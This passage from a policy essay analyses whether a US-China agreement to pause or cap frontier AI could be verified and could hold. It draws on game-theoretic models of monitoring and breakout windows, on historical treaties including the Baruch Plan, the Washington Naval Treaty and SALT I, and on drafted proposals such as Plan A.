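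Each government also has to think the monitoring worth its price, which Gan sets at 27 × m for each country. Cooperating is worth C − R = 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement can therefore hold only if

0.383/w ≤ 0.0556, or w ≥ 6.89 months

Gan calls 6.89 months of warning the critical window. With less warning, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than either country gains from the agreement. With more, an agreement can hold but isn't guaranteed to, because a government that expects its rival to race still does best by racing too.

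The deterrence in this model gives a nervous government little reassurance. With minimum monitoring, 68% of attempted breakouts succeed. Even if both governments spent everything that cooperation was worth to them, inspectors would catch only about half of breakouts within 12 months. Schelling (1980) noted in *The strategy of conflict* that long-term inspection depends mainly on negative evidence, meaning the absence of signs of cheating. Such evidence is weak when inspectors miss so much. A government that thought there was a 10% chance that its rival was cheating would still put the chance at about 7% if inspectors found nothing after a year of minimum monitoring.

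### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan's agreement stops capability research, but both countries keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. In his model, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. If B starts a secret programme a year into the pause, its own research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start, while the capability gap it has to close is the same size.

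When A is six months ahead, Gan treats the time B needs to catch up as A's response window. That time starts at 12 months under the diffusion assumptions in his simulations.

| Months into the pause | A's response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
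| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring becomes so burdensome that both governments would prefer the race, which has a payoff of 1.0. The agreement can last only until month 14.8 if A needs one month to restart its programme, and only until month 10.9 if it needs two. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause.

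An inspector who compared the two countries' best AI models every month during the pause would find A as far ahead as ever, even though A had lost half of its warning time. The same inspection rule could also become useless as the pause went on. If the treaty required breakouts to be detected within ten months, that would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

In Gan's equations, the response window shrinks only because compute grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. A pause in which neither country added chips would keep the window at its original length. This is a good reason to cap chips as well as capability, although researchers could still shorten the window by finding better methods.

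### Unequal and equal rivals compared

Gan varied his baseline to see how the agreement fares between countries that are more alike. In the baseline, B's own research runs at 13% of A's full speed. The next table shows the results of raising that percentage, and then of making the two countries equal in both compute and capability. The last two rows use the baseline, except that A expects more than half of the control in a race.

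| Case | Response window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six months ahead, B's own research at 13% of A's speed | 12.0 | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| A six months ahead, B's own research at 27% | 9.1 | 6.89 | Month 8.0 |
| A six months ahead, B's own research at 42% | 7.6 | 6.89 | Month 2.5 |
| A six months ahead, equal compute | 4.4 | 6.89 | Can't start |
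| Full equality, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 6.89 | Can't start |
| Full equality, a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 6.89 | Month 5.7 |
| Full equality, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.89 | Month 12.4 |
| Full equality, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 6.89 | Month 22.8 |
| Baseline, but A expects 55% of control | 12.0 | 8.94 | Month 10.8 |
| Baseline, but A expects 60% of control | 12.0 | 11.15 | Month 2.9 |

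A follower with equal compute closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. Unlike the baseline follower, which relies mostly on copying, it doesn't slow down as the gap closes, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The 27% row may be the closest to China's position, based on the estimate of Chinese compute that Anthropic cites.

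Giving the follower more compute has a similar effect to shrinking the leader's lead. Gan calculates that, without diffusion, an agreement at the baseline cost can start only if A is at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute. The minimum lead is 7.3 months if the follower has half of A's compute and 4.9 months if it has a quarter.

When the countries are level, a cheat is in front at once. If that alone were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter it. Gan therefore supposes that a breakout becomes decisive when the cheat has made as much progress as it would normally make in Δ months at full speed. After d months of the pause, the response window for either country is

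w = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1)/2^(d/12)]

The term 2^(d/12) is how much faster research has become since the pause began. If Δ is 12, the window is 12 months at the start and 12 × log₂(1.5), or 7.0 months, a year later. It falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 12.4.

Cheaper monitoring helps equal rivals a great deal. Halving its cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, short enough for an agreement with a follower that has equal compute and is six months behind. By Gan's formulas, that agreement could last about five months. An agreement between full equals could last until month 11 if a six-month lead is decisive. With a clear leader, halving the cost extends the agreement from month 18.9 to at least month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause that Gan models.

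An agreement can also last longer if it commits both countries to the same amount of safety research. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. If that cut applies to the 10% risk in his game, the payoff from complying rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

### When the leader expects to win the race

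The last two rows of the table are evidence against inequality. If A expects 55% of control in a race, B expects 45%. B's payoff from complying falls to 2.32 and its payoff from racing to 0.88, but a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. B now has more to gain from cheating and less to gain from the agreement, so it needs closer monitoring but will accept less of it. The critical window rises to 8.94 months. If B expected 55% instead, the agreement could last until month 25.7.

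Gan holds the stakes equal when he calculates the advantage of a lead, so the advantage comes from the lead's effect on warning time. A real leader would probably expect to win more than half of the time, and a longer lead would raise that expectation. If a longer lead raised A's expected share from 50% to 60%, it would make an agreement easier only if it also added more than four months to A's response window. Gan varies the lead and the stakes separately, so his results don't show which effect would be larger.

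### What counts as decisive

Gan judges breakouts by different standards depending on whether the rivals start equal. If country A is ahead of country B, he treats B's breakout as decisive once B draws level, but if they start equal, he treats a breakout as decisive only once the cheating country is Δ months ahead. This favours the equal case, because a country that has only drawn level has no lead.

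Drawing level with the leader may not be decisive for a follower that breaks out, since the leader still finishes first in Gan's simulation of a 36-month halt. Gan accepts that the follower's breakout wouldn't be decisive if only finishing first mattered. His result depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself, for instance because the country in front could use its better AI to attack before anyone reached the top of the capability index. An agreement between equals could last until month 22.8 if a breakout were decisive only when the cheating country reached the top, which is longer than the baseline agreement with a clear leader.

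He also keeps the follower's response window, the time B would have to answer a breakout by A, fixed at 12 months. But A's secret programme would speed up as its compute grew, just as B's would. If a breakout by A becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of progress, B's warning shrinks faster than A's, and the agreement can last only until month 12.4, the same as for full equals with a 12-month decisive lead.

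Even this assumes that A has to make 12 months' progress from where it stands. Suppose instead that a country needs a 12-month lead over the other. If A and B start level, each would have to make 12 months' progress in secret, but if A starts six months ahead, it needs only six months more. Gan didn't run this case, but his formula gives B a response window of six months at the start, which is too short for any agreement at the baseline cost. At half the cost, an agreement could last until month 11, compared with month 26 if the countries start level.

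In that case A would have plenty of warning, since B would have to make up six months and then gain another 12. But an agreement has to deter both governments, so how long it can last depends on B's shorter warning time. A lead therefore gives more useful warning if the main danger is that the follower draws level, and parity gives more if the danger is that either country gets far ahead.

### How much depends on invented payoffs

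Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, his formulas give a critical window of 8.9 months, and the agreement can last only until about month 11 instead of month 18.9. If control is worth 2, a successful breakout is worth 1.6, the same as complying. Neither government would then need much deterring, and the shrinking window wouldn't matter. Month 18.9 therefore illustrates how the model works and has no value as a forecast.

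The dangers in the game are also much milder than in Gan's own simulations, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, A would rather let B break out unanswered than join a race that would probably kill everyone. B would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter B at the start. After about six months, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for A's threat to join one to be believable. At the baseline cost, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a scenario where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, A's threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

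Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, pointed out that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He distinguished measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that go further. Gan's game includes only the first kind, since a cheat who is caught gets the payoff of an ordinary race. The economist Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, considered such restoration the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, because each side expects the other to abstain only as long as it abstains itself.

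A harsher response would make an agreement possible with less warning. Suppose the other government also sabotaged the cheat's data centres, so that a cheat caught in time ended up with 0 instead of 1.0. The chance of detection needed for deterrence would fall from 32% to 22%, and the critical window from 6.89 months to about 4.4. Full equals with a 6-month decisive lead could then keep an agreement for about six months. A believable threat of sabotage could therefore make up for some of the warning time lost under parity, as long as it didn't provoke a wider conflict. Gan's game leaves out false alarms, which would make harsh punishment more dangerous.

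### How much of a breakout a country could hide

Gan assumes that a cheating country runs its whole research programme in secret, which seems unlikely under a cap that counts chips. A country that could hide only a tenth of its research compute would progress about a third as fast. Against an equal rival, it would take 14.5 months to build a 6-month lead, and an agreement at the baseline cost could last until month 17 instead of failing to start. Counting chips could therefore help equal rivals even if inspectors missed some of them, because a smaller secret programme would give the other side more time. But a smaller programme would also be harder to find, so the same spending might produce fewer findings.

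Gan assumes that inspectors have the same chance of catching a cheat every month, but the early stages of a breakout might be almost invisible. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a country would eventually have to test its ideas on far more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

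In Gan's formula, a stage of a breakout that inspectors can't detect has the same effect as a delay in responding. With a clear leader and a 12-month response window, the agreement can start only if this undetected stage is shorter than about five months. If it lasts two months, the agreement can continue until month 10.9. If the two sides are fully equal and a 6-month lead would be decisive, they have no time to spare even when inspectors can detect a breakout from its first day.

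### Pacing while some progress stays hidden

Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result for two companies that are equally advanced and pacing their development. In this version of their model, each company sees only the AI models its rival has deployed, and companies deploy each model a fixed time L after building it. A company can therefore race for time L before its rival notices. If the rival then races too, the cheat keeps its lead of L × (1 − g), where g is again the speed of safety progress.

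At a moderate level of danger, pacing can last only if L is no longer than a threshold L*. Take the numbers from the earlier example of a leader deciding whether to slow down. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, their formula gives the value of cheating as

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

In the model, pacing forever is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if rivals see each other's progress immediately, 0.382 if they see it after a delay of 0.3, and 0.408 if the delay is 0.9. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a delay of about 0.61, which is L*. These delays are in the model's units of time, which don't correspond to months.

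The threshold exists only at moderate levels of danger. When the danger is low, the companies can't pace forever, however quickly they see each other's progress. When it is high enough, they can pace however long it takes them to see that progress, because racing isn't worth the risk even for a company whose rival never responds. Gan's game gives a different result at high levels of danger because he assumes that a breakout always benefits the side that attempts it if the other doesn't respond, and great danger makes the other side less likely to respond.

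This result suggests that parity doesn't rule out a lasting agreement if each side can see the other's unreleased work soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay. A secret government laboratory would be a harder case than a company, because it might never deploy its best model where a rival could see it.

### Why small violations matter more under a low limit

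Nuclear planners met a similar problem when they considered limits on missiles. Schelling and Morton Halperin, two theorists of such limits, defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. In an example from Schelling's *The strategy of conflict*, a country must have 100 missiles left after a first strike to retaliate, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of them.

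| Missiles the defender has | Shots needed at each missile | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | Just over 200 |
| 400 | 2 | More than 800 |
| 800 | 3 | More than 2,400 |

If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, a country could become able to disarm its rival by hiding a few more. With a limit of 400, it would have to hide more than 400, and with a limit of 800, more than 1,600. The lower the equal limit, the more a small violation matters and the closer the inspections have to be.

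Part of this applies to chips. Suppose B secretly keeps 500,000 chips above its limit, and both countries start to race openly once A finds out. If the treaty had allowed five million chips each, B would have 10% more than A, and its research would be about 5% faster. If the treaty had allowed only 500,000 each, B would have twice as many chips as A, and its research would be about 40% faster. A very low equal limit would therefore require inspectors to find much smaller hidden stocks.

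High limits are less reassuring for chips than for missiles. A country with more missiles can count on more of them surviving an attack, so a high limit protects both sides. More chips would let A recover faster after B broke out, but they would also let either country break out faster if it could use them without the other noticing.

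## Whether a lead helps or hinders reaching an agreement

One view is that a strong lead produces the best agreement, because the leading country, A, can offer to hold back, threaten to resume if Country B cheats, and set terms that B must accept to avoid falling further behind. The opposite view is that a lead hinders agreement, because B will refuse any terms that make its inferiority permanent and A will feel too safe to see any need for an agreement.

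### What a lead does to the terms

Suppose a race would leave countries A and B with benefits worth 70 units in total, after allowing for the risk of disaster, and an agreement would leave them with 100. If A expects 50 units from a race and B expects 20, any division of the 100 between 50–50 and 80–20 leaves both at least as well off as racing. If A's lead grows, and it now expects 60 and B expects 10, the acceptable divisions run from 60–40 to 90–10. A gets better terms, but the agreement is no harder to reach, because it still offers the two countries 30 more units than a race.

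Agreement becomes difficult when the governments disagree about how a race would go. If A, the leader, expects to get 60 units from racing and B, confident of catching up, expects 45, they want at least 105 units between them from an agreement that has only 100 to share. A lead can also make A careless about the danger of a race. If A thinks a race would be safe, it will value racing more and see less to gain by stopping.

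B may also doubt that A will keep its word, which is Powell's commitment problem again. Gan found that a follower has more to gain from cheating when the leader expects to win a race.

### The American case for negotiating from strength

On 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He doubted that the same talks would be happening if China were that far ahead. He also expected to put American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world" (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). Anthropic makes the same argument when it claims that a large lead gives Washington leverage.

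According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, saying that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The talks alone fit either explanation, but Beijing does seem to have wanted them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement.

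Some evidence also suggests that the American lead worries Beijing. *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg article, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos model as a weapon against China. The same people said the officials asked why Anthropic denied them access to it for normal purposes. This worry could make a follower more willing to negotiate, but it could equally lead the follower to spend more on catching up.

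Bessent was talking about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which both countries could do without losing their places in the race. His position on a mutual slowdown was different. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, reports that on 8 September he said, "We can't pause", because the Chinese wouldn't. A week later President Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Both men sound worried that the lead is too small to risk, rather than so secure in it that they see no need for an agreement.

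A leader can bargain from strength only if it is willing to give something up when the other side complies. Washington could most obviously offer to slow its own AI development or ease access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, argues that the United States should reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep export controls out of the talks, which they would limit to a modest exchange of technical practices. Both positions make sense if the aim is to preserve the lead. But if Washington refuses either to ease its controls or to slow down, Beijing has no reason to sign an agreement, even though it has reason to fear the American lead.

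What a lead can achieve in negotiations also depends on how much the leading state asks for. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, draws on research on economic pressure to argue that no amount of pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential. It argues that the United States, through its controls, asked China to accept indefinite American dominance, and that China chose self-sufficiency instead. The essay is not an authority on Chinese decision-making, but its distinction between existential and lesser interests is useful. A lead might be enough to get Beijing to agree to joint testing, yet far from enough to get it to accept second place permanently.

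### A deal before the lead disappears, or no deal

Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that the United States should compete hard and negotiate at the same time. They expect China to develop very powerful AI whatever the United States does. They think export controls have slowed China's progress, but that China has enough skilled engineers and will eventually get the computing power it needs. If they are right, the United States' bargaining advantage shrinks every year, and it should use that advantage while it lasts.

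Brundage and Werner are also more worried than Bessent about how Beijing sees the American lead. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety, merge their AI companies into a national champion or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan. Brundage and Werner think China could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. They therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to destabilise the Chinese government, and to reach an agreement before China fully mobilises its industry. Each side would check that the other was keeping its commitments, probably by tracking its use of compute.

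It is hard for A to threaten and reassure B at once. By threatening to resume, A reminds B that it could pull away whenever it likes, which is what B needs reassurance about. A can do both only if its restraint depends on something B can control, such as whether B stays under its cap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy has failed to do both. It says that the chip controls, designed to keep China behind, have blocked a global safety regime that couldn't work without China.

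The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talks with China but opposes signing any agreement. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it warns that an agreement could fail in two ways. A party could leave openly and build what it likes while the others are still adjusting, as Japan did with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Or it could stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be vulnerable to both, because nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules.

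The biological weapons example is strong, but that convention had no inspections. It is evidence against signing an agreement that nobody can check, and is less relevant to an agreement with inspectors in every large data centre. R Street's objection also doesn't depend much on who is ahead, because two equal rivals would have the same reason to distrust a promise they couldn't verify.

### What Chinese officials and scholars ask for

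Chinese statements about AI repeatedly mention equality, by which they mostly mean an equal say in the rules and an equal right to develop. Xi (2026) opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In a passage about helping poorer countries build their own capacity, he also warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI.

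Chinese diplomats had made similar demands in less prominent forums. In 2024, China's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that developing countries wished to develop AI and use it peacefully on equal terms. A year later it said that a few countries must not monopolise AI's development or governance.

These texts contain no demand for as many chips as the United States has. But they make it hard to win support for a freeze in Beijing, because a freeze would put China's smaller allowance in writing. In an interview published by Pekingnology, the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan was asked whether a fear of missing a technological revolution shapes China's collective memory. He replied that the concern certainly exists. Earlier industrial revolutions took place in Europe and America and reached China late.

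The most specific Chinese terms for talks on AI come from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking. On 30 August it set two conditions. The two countries would have to decide together which issues are security threats and which are only technological competition, and Washington would have to show that its rules bind American companies too. According to Bloomberg, the account described the American idea of "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order partly written by American companies. The post also alleged that Anthropic's coding tool sent users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026).

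The second condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. The Center for American Progress points out that Washington had already restricted the release of several American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones. It also thinks Chinese leaders may have a selfish reason to want limits, because they probably believe they can control their own laboratories and would be more afraid of an American company releasing a dangerous system under pressure from investors. If so, China would have a reason to sign even while it is behind, since a cap that slowed the United States would protect China from American mistakes.

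Export controls are a bigger obstacle. When Amodei called in September for a slowdown that would keep China behind, the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry, according to KPBS. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had made the same complaint about Anthropic's May paper, saying it proposed ways to slow China down when it should have called for dialogue. The controls were already an issue in 2024, when the two governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

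A's export controls affect the terms of a cap as well as the mood of the talks. If a treaty allowed each side five million chips but the controls kept B at two million, B could not reach the limit even though it was the same for both sides.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet. She also says that Beijing hasn't publicly set out a clear agenda. Washington did the opposite of what she advised in November, adding a chip restriction three days before the Shenzhen summit, but the presidents still met. Export controls evidently don't prevent talks, but nobody has yet tested whether China would sign a cap while the controls remain in force.

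### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States has once before offered to accept limits while it had a total lead. In June 1946 it had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, beginning with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could use a veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

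Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then settle the details of control. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

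The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan seems to clearly support the view that followers won't agree to give up their chance to catch up. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme first, while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period. Even after dismantling them, only the United States would have known how to build more.

But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before he saw any American offer, and he may never have been willing to stop it. Moscow also objected to foreign inspectors. It still refused to admit them in 1972, when it had more missile launchers than the United States, so its objection didn't come only from being behind. Even with a more generous timetable, the American offer might have failed over inspection.

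The monopoly did little to move the American side toward an agreement either. The United States continued its nuclear program while it negotiated. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and on 1 August President Truman signed a law that sharply restricted the sharing of atomic information. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. It took four years from the end of the war, with the help of spies who had passed on the American design. If American leaders had known how little time they had, they might have valued an agreement more. This is an example of the case in which the two sides' expectations add up to more than 100 units.

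### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, Japan accepted a lower limit on its battleships and battlecruisers than the United States and Britain. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were limited to 175,000 tons each. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships, built or under construction, if Britain and Japan would scrap 36 between them.

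The American position was strong because everyone could see that the United States would outbuild Japan without a treaty. The United States had a huge building programme under way and the industry to finish it, while Japan's navy already took about a third of the government's budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, concluded that Japan couldn't win a building race and was better off with a limit on American ships than without one. On this evidence, a leader that can credibly outbuild its rival gets good terms.

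Hughes had other advantages, though. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's instructions, so he knew Japan would settle for 60% of American tonnage although it was asking for 70%. Cost also pushed both sides towards a deal, and the threat to outbuild Japan was partly a bluff because Congress was tired of paying for battleships.

Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than 60% because its naval planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, which was not quite enough. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as strong. Japan accepted the lower figure after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific. An American fleet would then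 have had to fight thousands of miles from a well-equipped base. This limit on where the stronger navy could operate gave Japan back some of the security it lost by accepting fewer ships.

The arrangement lasted twelve years before Japan gave notice, on 29 December 1934, that it would leave. In talks that autumn, Japan had demanded the same upper limit for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

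Japan kept to the treaty for years, which suggests that the unequal ratio alone didn't make it unacceptable. The biggest change was in Japanese politics. Officers who had opposed the ratio from the start gained control of the navy, and a second treaty in 1930, which extended limits to smaller warships, gave them a popular cause. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had approved it. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. By 1934 a government that wanted to dominate China had little use for a treaty designed to keep peace in the Pacific. An equal limit would have deprived the ratio's opponents of a grievance that anyone could understand, but it probably wouldn't have held back a government with those aims.

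R Street Institute is only partly right to say that the treaty reorganised the competition in favour of the country willing to abandon it. The treaty did stop the Americans from building battleships, but in several other classes they hadn't built all the ships it allowed, and Congress didn't authorise the navy to build the rest until March 1934. Leaving the treaty also didn't help Japan for long. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70%, and in 1941 Japanese planners calculated that their navy would fall from about 70% of the American navy's strength to around 30% by 1944. The leader's threat to resume building was real but had failed to keep Japan in the treaty, and carrying it out gave Japan a reason to attack before the balance got worse.

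### SALT I and the Jackson amendment

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic nuclear missiles and bombers. The United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the Soviet Union signed a freeze on missile launchers, when it had more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles, up from fewer than 200 in 1964.

On 26 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known together as SALT I. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which gave both countries the same limits on missile defence. The other was a five-year interim agreement that held missile launchers at roughly the number each side had in place or under construction. The table gives approximate figures for bombers and warheads, which the interim agreement didn't limit.

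| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 150 |
| Strategic warheads | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

Either side could have more submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it retired the same number of older ones.

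The change between 1964 and 1972 is probably the best evidence that a follower signs only after it has caught up. But satellites had also improved greatly. A freeze in 1964 would have needed inspectors, whom Moscow wouldn't admit, while in 1972 each side could count the other's silos and submarines from space. Both governments also wanted to avoid the cost of a race in missile defences. Parity and satellite verification came at about the same time, so the case can't show which mattered more.

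The missile defence treaty gives some support to the case for negotiating from strength. At a summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea of limiting defences. The Senate narrowly preserved an American missile defence programme in August 1969, and Nixon argued that he needed it as something to trade. The Americans had the better technology, and Moscow had reason to want the programme stopped. Despite its lead, the United States eventually accepted the same limit as the Soviet Union.

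The United States chose to keep its lead in fitting several independently aimed warheads to one missile, and began deploying such missiles in 1970. Each side's proposals for a ban included terms the other was bound to reject, and the agreement left these warheads unlimited. The Soviet Union deployed its own within a few years, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of deploying them. A country that is ahead can therefore pass up a limit and regret it once its rival has the same weapon.

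Senator Henry Jackson then argued that the agreement gave the Soviet Union more launchers and that the Soviets would eventually fill their bigger missiles with warheads. On 14 September 1972 the US Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that didn't hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on an equal limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. The SALT II treaty of June 1979 also set equal totals. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never approved it.

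The United States had more than twice as many warheads when Jackson complained of inferiority. So his amendment had less to do with the balance of power at the time than with fear of where it was heading and the difficulty of defending a smaller number in public. American politicians objected to having 1,710 missile launchers against the Soviet Union's 2,358, so any successors who expect Beijing to accept a permanent 2 to 1 ratio in chips may be wrong. Equal limits in SALT II met the American objection, but they didn't save the treaty when US-Soviet relations collapsed.

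### Why chips are harder to bargain over than battleships

The two sides in the 1922 Washington naval treaty and the 1972 SALT I agreement could count the same weapons and roughly agree on what the counts meant. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, and the Washington treaty worked for over a decade without inspectors. The R Street Institute says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Inspectors could count chips, but better methods keep increasing how much each chip can do, much as multiple warheads increased the destructive power of the same number of launchers. Under SALT I, both sides added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement.

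The two governments also have a harder time agreeing on what would happen without a deal. Japanese and American admirals could both work out which country would have more battleships in 1928. American testers and DeepSeek disagreed even about how far behind DeepSeek's V4 model was, and nobody knows how the gap would change if both sides raced to much more capable systems. Each government can honestly believe that it would win a race.

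The leader's threat to answer a violation by racing is weaker if the follower can learn from the leader. When American laboratories train a better model, some of the progress spreads to Chinese ones, whereas Japan's fleet gained nothing when the United States built a battleship. Racing would therefore widen the lead by less than the leader's new progress. The Soviet atomic bomb is the closest of the historical cases in this respect, and the United States badly overestimated how long its advantage would last.

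Money also makes an AI cap harder to agree on than the naval treaty was. The treaty spared both governments a large bill for ships that earned nothing. AI chips earn revenue, so a cap would cost companies income even if it also saved them from spending more on the race. Leaders who signed a cap would have to explain to their own industries why they should give up a profitable business to guard against a danger that many people doubt.

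Finally, the older agreements gave the other side time to react if one side withdrew. Japan had to give two years' notice, and a battleship took longer than that to build. SALT I required only six months' notice, which was tolerable because neither side could change the nuclear balance much in that time. Six months matters more in AI, where it is about the length of the entire American lead.

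## How two drafted agreements treat the gap

Two groups have drafted US-China agreements detailed enough to show what would happen to the American lead, and neither tries to preserve it. The AI Futures Project would let Chinese companies catch up and then have both countries advance together under inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop both countries from training anything close to today's best systems.

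### Plan A's shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario, known as Plan A, that the group recommends but doesn't predict. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI systems would have begun rapidly improving themselves. Companies keep developing AI under joint supervision until 2035, when both countries pause with systems about as capable as the top human experts. They spend the next five years using these systems for safety research, among many other things. They move on to superintelligence in 2040, ten years later than it would have arrived without the deal.

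Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario who speaks only for himself, explains how the two countries would share control. They would license and inspect the few companies that design and make advanced chips. They would also trace the chips already sold and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. The group behind the scenario estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both governments would then cap how capable any AI system may be, and raise the cap for both countries at the same time and rate.

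Once the follower reached the ceiling, the two countries would have equal AI capabilities. Astral Codex Ten calls this an "enforced tie" and argues that China would find it attractive, since China is currently losing the race.

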